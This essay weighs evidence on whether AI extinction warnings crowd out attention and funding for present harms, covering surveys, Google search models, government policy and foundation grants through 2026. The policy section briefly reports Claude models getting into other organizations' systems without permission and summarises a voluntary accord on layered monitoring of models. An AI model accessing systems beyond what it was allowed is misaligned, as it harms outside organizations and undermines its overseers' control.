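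The change fits the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. But these were focus groups without a control group, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The August participants might also have been easier to persuade anyway. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the break-in, with the rest of the script unchanged.

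### An hour of argument at Harvard

Five headlines can convey only a little of any argument. An audience at Harvard University heard much more on 11 March 2026 from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience gave before and after the event.

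The mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change. People chose from a set of ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so near the center the median could move only in jumps of 20 points.

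An hour with one of the best-known advocates of the extinction argument moved the average by about 6 percent of the scale, roughly as much as the five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The questions and audiences differed too much for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that a longer argument doesn't necessarily have a much larger effect.

The Harvard figures are also weaker evidence of cause and effect. The audience was self-selected, about half of it did not complete both surveys, and there was no control group. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. The surveys had no questions about present harms, so they can't show whether people who became more afraid of extinction cared less about those harms.

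In its most useful result, 60 percent of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people who knew less about the issue. Extinction headlines might therefore have had less effect on readers in late 2026 than in early 2024, because more of them had already heard the argument.

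## What happened to public and government attention

If warnings of extinction draw people's attention away from present harms, they should change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. But in 2023, when existential risk reached the front pages, Google searches for the critics and organizations that work on present harms mostly held steady or grew. Government officials did drop some present harms from their agendas, though national security and economic growth explain those decisions at least as well as fear of extinction does.

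### Grunewald's model of Google searches

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the AI safety camp, noticed in 2023 that people were asserting or denying the distraction hypothesis without looking at the evidence. He collected several kinds of evidence, including Google search data from January 2022 onward. The search data covered 14 subjects: four topics, five people known for their work on present harms, and five organizations.

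Comparing the raw numbers would have been misleading. ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, so searches for extinction and for algorithmic bias could rise together even if neither affected the other. Grunewald therefore assumed a simple set of causes:

- General interest in AI affects interest in existential risk.
- General interest in AI also affects interest in each of the 14 subjects.
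- Interest in existential risk may have an effect of its own on each subject.

Only the last of these effects matters for the distraction hypothesis. If all the relationships are straight lines, the model for a subject such as Emily Bender amounts to this:

interest in Bender = a + b × interest in existential risk + c × general interest in AI + other causes

Distraction would make b negative, and spillover would make it positive. Grunewald measured interest in standard deviations, so if b is 0.3, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk raises interest in Bender by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move it from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

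The table shows his estimates for nine of the subjects. The last column compares average interest after the surge of attention to existential risk with average interest in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge.

| Subject | Estimated effect (b) | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
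| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to +0.37 | +0.1 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to +0.13 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to +0.29 | +0.9 |

The estimates for the other five people and organizations were all between −0.1 and +0.1. Four of the 14 intervals exclude zero, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Two of these effects are negative and two are positive, so the estimates show no sign of a general distraction.

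Grunewald names copyright as the only possible exception among present harms, and he considers that result fairly uninformative because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero. This effect is small, though "AI ethics" is the phrase closest to the field that critics say is losing out.

The two negative effects are on topics, and the two positive ones are on a critic and an organization. Reporters covering the extinction warnings needed someone to dispute the warnings, and Bender often did. People who then looked her up may have wanted to know why she dismissed the danger, without becoming more interested in biased software. Attention to critics is therefore an imperfect measure of attention to the harms they study.

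Grunewald also ran the model on people who warn about existential risk, for whom the effect should clearly be positive. The estimates were small, at 0.1 for both Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, 0.2 for Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, 0.3 for Stuart Russell and −0.1 for Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* was one of the events that set off the surge, so a method that finds an effect of only 0.1 for him could easily miss a real effect on someone else. The near-zero estimates are therefore weaker evidence against distraction than they first appear.

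### What the model has to assume

The estimates show cause and effect only if Grunewald's model leaves out nothing that influences both existential risk and the other subject. He acknowledges that it probably does leave something out. Suppose a television debate prompts viewers to look up both AI extinction and Bender, while searches for AI in general stay the same:

| Weekly searches | Without the debate | With the debate |
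|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI extinction | 100 | 150 |
| Bender, if extinction has no effect and the debate adds 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Bender, if extinction takes away 20 and the debate adds 20 | 100 | 100 |

In the third row, searches for Bender rise along with searches for extinction, so the model would show spillover where none exists. In the fourth row, interest in extinction reduces searches for her by 20, but the debate adds 20 back, so the model would show no effect. Adjusting for general interest in AI doesn't help in either case, because it did not change.

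The model also assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk, but not the reverse. This is doubtful for the spring of 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Presumably some people who had ignored the subject began to read about it then, and some of them went on to read about bias. These readers are counted under general interest, so the model may understate spillover.

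Random assignment avoids these problems. In *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, Friedrich describes a survey experiment on students in which making AI safety more salient raised support for solving the problems of AI ethics. The experiment was a four-week project for an AI governance course and measured opinions rather than behavior, but it found spillover, whereas the search data are ambiguous.

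The last column of the first table, which doesn't depend on the causal model, shows that interest in 11 of the 14 subjects was higher after the surge than before. This rules out a collapse of interest in present harms, but not distraction, because interest in AI ethics might have grown even more without the news about extinction. Interest in existential risk had also fallen back by then, so it may no longer have drawn much attention away from other subjects.

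### Followers on Twitter

Grunewald then looked at how many Twitter followers advocates for work on present harms had gained since just before ChatGPT's release. Their follower growth did not slow during or after the surge, and it seems to have sped up. The follower counts of Bender, Meredith Whittaker (president of the messaging service Signal) and Arvind Narayanan (a computer scientist who co-writes *AI Snake Oil*) each jumped suddenly around that time or soon after.

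These figures are evidence against the idea that the news about extinction left its critics without an audience. They are weaker evidence about what caused the gains, since nearly anyone who commented on AI in 2023 could have gained followers. A fairer test would compare these advocates with AI researchers who took no part in the dispute. Following one person also takes no time away from anyone else, whereas someone with half an hour to read about AI has to choose what to read.

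### Searches after a teenager's death

Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Suicide, a present harm, drew far more interest than extinction. Searches for extinction rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on them.

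Searches for "AI suicide" rose three times after reports of a death: in April 2023 (a Belgian man), October 2024 (Sewell Setzer) and August 2025 (Adam Raine). The last rise mattered most for policy because searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that Raine's death created interest in regulation after earlier warnings about extinction had failed to.

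But "near zero" may partly reflect how Google Trends draws its charts. When someone compares several search terms, Google gives the highest point across all of them a score of 100 and scales everything else to match. If "AI suicide" reached 100 in August 2025, a doubling of "AI regulation" from 1 to 2 in May 2023 would be almost invisible. Grunewald put each subject on its own scale, which makes small changes visible but prevents readers from comparing the subjects' popularity.

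The choice of search terms also affects the results. Someone who wanted to know about Europe's new AI law would probably have typed "AI Act", and someone alarmed by Hinton might have searched for his name, but "AI suicide" closely matches what a person would type after hearing about a death linked to a chatbot. Only one of the three deaths coincided with a visible rise in searches for regulation, so a tragic story was evidently not enough by itself. The Raine story involved a detailed lawsuit against the maker of the world's best-known chatbot, which gave people a reason to ask what the law allowed.

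Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide story. If they are right, news about a present harm led some people to look up a future one. They caution that search data are volatile and don't predict whether people will stay interested or act.

### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Joe Biden signed the first major American policy on AI to follow the surge. If the warnings had pushed present harms aside, his order would probably have neglected those harms.

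Government attention to AI still included present harms. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. It also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found critics who thought it would be hard to enforce or focused too little on how companies build AI, but none who complained that it ignored present harms.

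Congress also stayed interested in present harms. Between June and November 2023, members introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes, election interference and labeling AI-made content. But introducing a bill is easy, and most bills never become law. An executive order can also cover many subjects without showing how much staff time each will get. These documents are good evidence that officials had not forgotten present harms, but they can't show whether officials worked less on those harms than they otherwise would have.

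Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, which ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous models.

### The Bletchley Park summit

The agenda of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, leaned much more toward catastrophe. The first day had eight roundtables, of which four were about risks and four about what companies, governments and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the subjects of the four on risk:

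1. Misuse of the most advanced AI, including for biological attacks and cyberattacks
2. Unpredictable leaps in what AI can do
3. Loss of control over AI
4. Effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality

Three of the four roundtables therefore concerned catastrophic risks, but the roundtables are harder to sort by whether the harms they discussed were past, present or future. Participants in the first thought that existing models already made attacks slightly easier. Those in the third agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but saw too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. Participants in the fourth used the word "existential" for harms that AI ethics researchers study, calling AI an existential threat to democracy, civil rights and equality.

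The organizers had explained their choice before the event in a guide, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that they did not mean to "minimise the wider societal risks", including misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. They thought that national governments and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better placed to deal with these.

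Grunewald considers the summit some evidence of crowding out, but finds the executive order stronger evidence against it. An international meeting naturally concentrates on dangers that cross borders, just as an environmental summit might focus on climate change and leave litter to local councils, even if its organizers care a lot about litter.

The comparison works only if someone else deals with the other problems. The Council of Europe at least tried. In September 2024 it opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature, and Britain was among the first to sign. But the bodies that the organizers named rarely get as much press coverage or attract as many senior politicians as Bletchley did. At the summit, catastrophic risks clearly took time that the roughly 100 participants could have spent on bias, but the agenda doesn't show whether bias got less attention from governments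 overall.

### Britain drops bias from its institute's remit

Britain also announced its AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing AI models: uses that could help criminals or weapons makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The tests of effects on society would cover biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, manipulation and harm to democracy.

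On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

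Critics objected to the AI Safety Institute dropping its focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

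Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which ruled out bias as a subject, because bias had been a priority in 2023. Both statements could be true if the institute had done little work on bias since then. The number of its staff working on effects on society before and after February 2025 would settle the matter. Freedom of speech, which the government also ruled out, had not been a priority in 2023.

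In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that his department was dealing with bias through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

The renaming is the clearest case in which a government dropped a present harm from an AI body's remit while keeping possible catastrophes in it. The official reasoning ranks harms by how serious they are, as does the argument for putting extinction first. But fear of extinction explains the rest of the decision poorly. The institute gained work on fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms, and lost the word "safety", which the people most worried about extinction use for their field.

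Politics at the time suggests a better explanation. In the same week, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. According to Fortune (2025), Kyle's message was very similar when he said the changes would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". The announcement of the new name also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services.

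The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit. Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation sees the new name as a sign that governments had moved from managing risks to promoting action, and attributes this partly to a backlash after superintelligence failed to appear. The foundation shares the view that panic about extinction distracts from bias and privacy. Yet if its account of the backlash is correct, governments were already much less concerned about extinction by early 2025, and their new agenda was no more favorable to work on bias.

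### Washington in 2026

Trump's first measures in 2026 were mainly about security. In June he signed an order on advanced AI, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents as a way to protect American inventions and critical systems from cyberattacks without stifling companies. The order also set up a separate process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles says this could confuse companies about which agency to deal with.

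Then came the break-in at Hugging Face and the extinction warnings of September. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he now prefers for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, they agreed to set up four layers of control:

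1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems
3. An outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this

The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it makes self-regulation Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the White House announced in December that the six companies would have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year.

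Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was using its existing powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). By early December, members of Congress had also made three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The table sorts the measures' main provisions by the harms they address.

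| Measure | Past harms | Present harms | Future harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC probe | Records of safety incidents | Privacy policies and current safeguards | None directly |
| White House accord | None directly | Cyberattacks and unintended hacking by models | Help with biological and chemical weapons; misaligned new models |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | None directly | Evaluation of advanced models | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
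| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | None directly | Evaluation of advanced models | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers' liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Some provisions could go in more than one column. Liability, for example, compensates people for past harm but also gives companies a reason to prevent future accidents. An evaluator who tests a new model for dangerous abilities may discover that it gives children harmful advice.

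Even so, the harms at the center of AI ethics are hard to find in the table. The main provisions cover powerful models and their developers, whereas biased lending, stolen wages and unfair benefit decisions often involve simpler software. A critic could reasonably say that the federal government had adopted the safety community's list of concerns.

Past harms drew much of the government attention, however. The accord's clause on unintended hacking came after three of the companies that signed it had reported such incidents. One of them, Anthropic, had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission. Politicians had heard predictions of rogue AI for years, but they acted on this scale only after one of those predictions had come true.

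Britain's agenda moved in the same direction. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) announced plans to use AI for cyber defense, prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, and consider rules for reporting near misses. It also named loss of control as a danger to essential services such as hospitals. The AI Security Institute is testing the latest models and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work.

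### Looking for displacement

To show that one agenda displaced another, we would need evidence that the same officials did less about bias because they were doing more about extinction. A measure that covers extinction and leaves out bias isn't enough. Displacement is unlikely for the US government as a whole, because Trump revoked Biden's protections against biased AI some 20 months before the warnings of September 2026. He has also resisted both sides' calls for strict regulation.

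Governments have also addressed present harms outside the major federal proposals of late 2026. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them. State governments passed their own laws on chatbots and sued OpenAI over harm to children. A count limited to the major federal proposals would miss these actions and overstate the neglect of present harms.

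Present and future harms have competed for attention for longer in environmental policy. Air pollution already contributes to about 10 percent of deaths worldwide, while many of the worst effects of climate change lie in the future. Grunewald considered whether concern about climate change had distracted governments from air pollution. Rich countries had largely brought air pollution under control before they turned to climate change, and its share of deaths has fallen worldwide over three decades, though not in low-income countries. He notes that the decline does not rule out a distraction, since pollution might otherwise have fallen faster.

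Every measure of attention to AI has the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the statement on extinction. Researchers could get closer by counting the hearings that bodies with limited time, such as congressional committees, held on each kind of harm before and after the surges of May 2023 and September 2026. They would still have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of changes of government. The British institute stopped working on bias seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives, and Biden's Republican successor revoked his order.

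## What happened to funding and research effort

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the biggest funder of AI safety was on track to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026, about six times as much as in 2024. Organizations that study present harms get far less, but some of the best known have more money than they did before existential risk became front-page news in 2023. There is still no clear case of a funder cutting grants for present harms to pay for work on future ones.

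The best proof of distraction would be a funder moving money from present harms to future ones. For example, a foundation might spend $4 million on research into biased software and $1 million on research into loss of control one year, then $2 million and $3 million the next. If the foundation instead changed nothing and a new donor gave $5 million for research into loss of control, work on bias would fall from 80 to 40 percent of the total, but its funding would stay at $4 million. This could still involve some distraction, because the new donor might have paid for work on bias if nobody had warned about extinction. Grant records can't show what the donor would have done in that case.

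### Ford, MacArthur and the groups they support

Besides his search data, Grunewald compiled grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics. The recipients were the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. The grants ran for different lengths of time, so the table converts them to yearly rates. It also adds the foundations' later grants for general support. A dash means the record used here has no such grant.

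| Funder and recipient | Approved in 2021 | Approved in 2023 | Approved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million | $0.36 million |
| Ford to DAIR | $0.40 million | $0.55 million | $0.71 million |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $0.50 million | – | $0.44 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million | – |

Grunewald lists Ford's first DAIR grant as lasting three years, which works out to $0.33 million a year. The Ford Foundation dates the grant from October 2021 to March 2024. Over those 30 months, it comes to about $0.4 million a year, so the increase to $0.55 million was a little over a third, not the two-thirds that Grunewald's figures imply.

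The Algorithmic Justice League's fourfold increase also looks larger than it was. The Ford Foundation spread its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years, but it had given the League about $200,000 in each of the two years before 2021. If each of those earlier grants covered one year, the 2023 rate was about double the rate before 2021.

On the other hand, yearly rates for single grants don't show how the grants overlap. If each grant is spread evenly over its months, Ford's support for the League rose from $0.11 million in 2022 to $0.56 million in 2024 and $0.68 million in 2025, then slipped to $0.61 million in 2026. Its support for DAIR rose from $0.40 million in 2022 to $1.27 million in 2025, then fell to $0.87 million. The last two DAIR figures include part of a $1 million Ford grant for a cooperative of African language technology startups, which does not really count as research on AI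 harms.

Some of this money is easy to miss because, according to the Ford Foundation's records, the League received its three Ford grants through three different organizations, most recently Allied Media Projects. Anyone who searched the database for only one of these organizations would conclude that Ford had started or stopped funding the League when only the intermediary had changed.

### Why the 2023 grants came too early

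The Ford Foundation approved its larger grant to the League in August 2023, less than three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Foundations often spend months on a grant, so Ford's staff may well have started on this one before the statement. Grunewald could not tell whether MacArthur's 2023 grants came before or after the surge of news. He concluded only that the worst and most immediate outcomes, such as a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics, were implausible.

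Long grants further delay evidence of a change in priorities. If a program officer had lost interest in bias in June 2023, Ford would still have been paying the League under its 2021 grant until March 2026. The change would show up when grants came up for renewal, so the 2025 column is more informative than the 2023 one.

Under Ford Foundation's *General Support*, DAIR received 30 percent more per year than under its previous grant, while the League received 20 percent less per year from Ford. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed AI Research Institute* page lists $800,000 for DAIR over 22 months, about 13 percent less per year than in 2021. None of these changes comes with evidence that fear of extinction caused it. A renewal can shrink because the recipient has found other donors, or because the first grant paid for setting up the organization.

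The same delay applies to the warnings of September 2026, so grants approved by December can't show how those warnings will affect foundation budgets in 2027 or 2028.

### Two coalitions of ten foundations

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten American philanthropies announced a joint initiative on AI in the public interest. The funders described the money differently, although people often cite the initiative as a pledge of more than $200 million for present harms. In the joint press release, published by the Ford Foundation, they were "collectively contributing more than $200 million". The MacArthur Foundation wrote that they were "already investing" that amount. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said that the ten "have" invested $200 million in the field.

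If the $200 million was mostly money the foundations had already committed, it isn't evidence that they increased their giving after the spring of 2023. But ten funders were willing to advertise their work on rights, workers and accountability five months after the statement on extinction. They also looked beyond present harms, and Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) describes steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

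In 2025 another coalition of ten foundations, Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists the coalition's five priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Six of the ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, had also taken part in the 2023 initiative, but four members of the 2023 group, including Open Society, did not join. The two totals cover different funders, subjects and periods, so comparing them doesn't show how fast funding grew.

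Humanity AI also pays for much besides work on harms. The coalition describes its first pooled grants, from May 2026, in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organizations got $500,000 each. They included DAIR and the AI Now Institute, but also the Council on Foreign Relations and Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember. Another $3 million went to a project that begins with public discussions of AI in libraries. The remaining $10 million was for an open call that summer.

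The MacArthur Foundation's separate grants in support of the coalition are just as varied. Of its first $10 million, it gave $2 million to the London School of Economics for a forum on AI and social science, and $2 million to AI Now for work on national security and AI. Counting all of Humanity AI's money as funding for work on present harms would considerably overstate how much researchers who study bias or surveillance receive.

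Even so, the coalition is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction has deprived this side of the field of funding. Two years after the surge of 2023, its members promised what MacArthur calls new investments. Spillover may explain this, but a simpler explanation is that AI had by then spread into schools, offices and newsrooms, which these foundations already cared about.

### The growth of Coefficient Giving

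Coefficient Giving's own figures for technical AI safety, security and building up the field are comparable from year to year:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion |

These are commitments, which recipients may spend over several years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that funding for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Comparing that $46 million with the broader total of $351 million would make the growth look even faster, almost eightfold in a year, when the broader total only doubled.

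The March 2026 letter warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Then in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It made these commitments before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so September's headlines can't explain them. The funder cites rapid progress in AI, forecasts that very powerful systems may be only a few years away, and a possible wave of new donors, for whom it wants larger organizations to be ready. It has funded AI safety since 2015, so it did not depend on news coverage to learn about the subject.

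Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

Grants to AI Now give a rough comparison on the other side. The Ford Foundation approved about $1 million for it in November 2025, and its *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* of concentrated power in the technology industry added $367,500. With the grants from MacArthur and Humanity AI, the total is about $3.9 million. The grants cover different periods, AI Now has other donors, and technical research needs expensive computing, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain. Critics are right that existential risk gets much more money per organization.

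That money may not have come at the expense of work on AI's present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare, housing and pandemic prevention. If AI safety had taken money from anything else in its budget, these causes would have been more likely to lose out than research on algorithmic bias. According to the letter, there were "some zero-sum budget decisions" between funds, but nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, confirms one of these increases, reporting that Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026.

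Coefficient Giving also describes staff time, rather than money, as the main limit on its AI work. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. A funder in that position has little to gain from cutting another cause, at least for now.

### Money from OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could soon outspend everyone else. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and community programs. Fortune (2026) reported that this would include work to soften AI's effects on employment and on mental health, especially children's. The money therefore covers present harms, possible future harms and the search for cures, and working out how much goes to each would require a breakdown by project.

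It also describes planned spending rather than payments made. The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, while its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $1 in grants for every $4,000 in holdings, although the foundation can't readily spend shares in a private company.

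The first wave of the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, $40.5 million for 208 community groups, would account for nearly all of those 2025 grants (OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). In October 2026 the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits, including arts groups and local newsrooms, to explore how AI might help their work, though they may decide not to use it at all (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). Because these grants pay for communities' own experiments with AI, few of them belong in a comparison of research on bias with research on extinction.

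Company commitments are even harder to compare. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) that the $1 billion OpenAI promised for cyberdefense in September 2026 consists of AI tools, training and technical help for the operators of essential services. Companies can set the dollar value of their own software, so these commitments are hard to compare with the cash that nonprofits need to pay salaries.

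### Funders who pay for both kinds of work

A funder with grants on both sides is the best place to look for displacement, because its staff could move money from one to the other. The Packard Foundation helped found both coalitions. According to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page, it also gave $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists together to discuss reducing AI risks.

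Packard's first grant to the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025, came from its budget for special initiatives. The second, $150,000 in 2026, came from its program on democracy, rights and governance, where one would expect an AI ethics group to apply, so the two kinds of work may well compete there. Showing that one displaced the other would require evidence that Packard refused or cut a grant to make room, and $150,000 is small compared with Packard's share of a $500 million coalition.

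In the grants described here, the Ford Foundation has hardly shifted toward work on catastrophic risks. The closest it came was a $200,000 grant in November 2023 for a working group on AI policy, which it described as addressing "near- and long-term harms" together. Among governments, Britain came closer to such a shift when its AI Security Institute dropped bias from its subjects in 2025. But this would have displaced money only if spending on bias fell across the government and the savings went to work on catastrophic risks.

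Recipients can sometimes report losses that grant databases miss. Joy Buolamwini complained in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and lawmakers' attention. Her own Algorithmic Justice League received $500,000 from MacArthur and $400,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation that year, in addition to the $1.33 million from Ford. This doesn't refute her, because her point was about the whole field. A well-known group may thrive while lesser-known ones fail, and a database of approved grants doesn't list applicants who received nothing.

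Money for AI safety could also hurt work on present harms by drawing researchers away from it, even if no funder cuts a grant. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talented people. A computer scientist who can audit a lending model can often test a chatbot for dangerous abilities too, and a safety organization with $35 million a year can offer her much more than DAIR can. AI companies pay even more, and Coefficient Giving says some of its own candidates could earn millions of dollars a year there. If such offers draw people away from AI ethics, the loss will appear in staff lists and publications, not in grant totals.

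### Who writes papers with whom

Publications do show a division between the two communities. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety.
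2. They kept about 11,800 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged from titles and abstracts whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This left 6,442 papers.
4. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list. They found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both.
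5. They gave each author a score based on his or her papers, dropped everyone with only one paper, and examined the links between the remaining 4,564 co-authors.

The model's judgments were fairly reliable. On 120 test papers, it agreed with one human reader on 109 and with the other on 113.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within a single field, either safety or ethics. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both fields' figures but is counted only once in the total. By these percentages, about 469 of every 1,000 collaborations were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. If authors had chosen partners regardless of field, about half of collaborations would still have been within a single field.

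Part of the separation comes from the method. An author's label depends on the same papers that create the co-authorship links, so two people who wrote all their papers together must get the same label. An author with only safety papers can never have a co-author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count for both. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this also breaks the built-in connection between co-authors' labels. The check therefore can't show how much of the 83 percent that connection explains.

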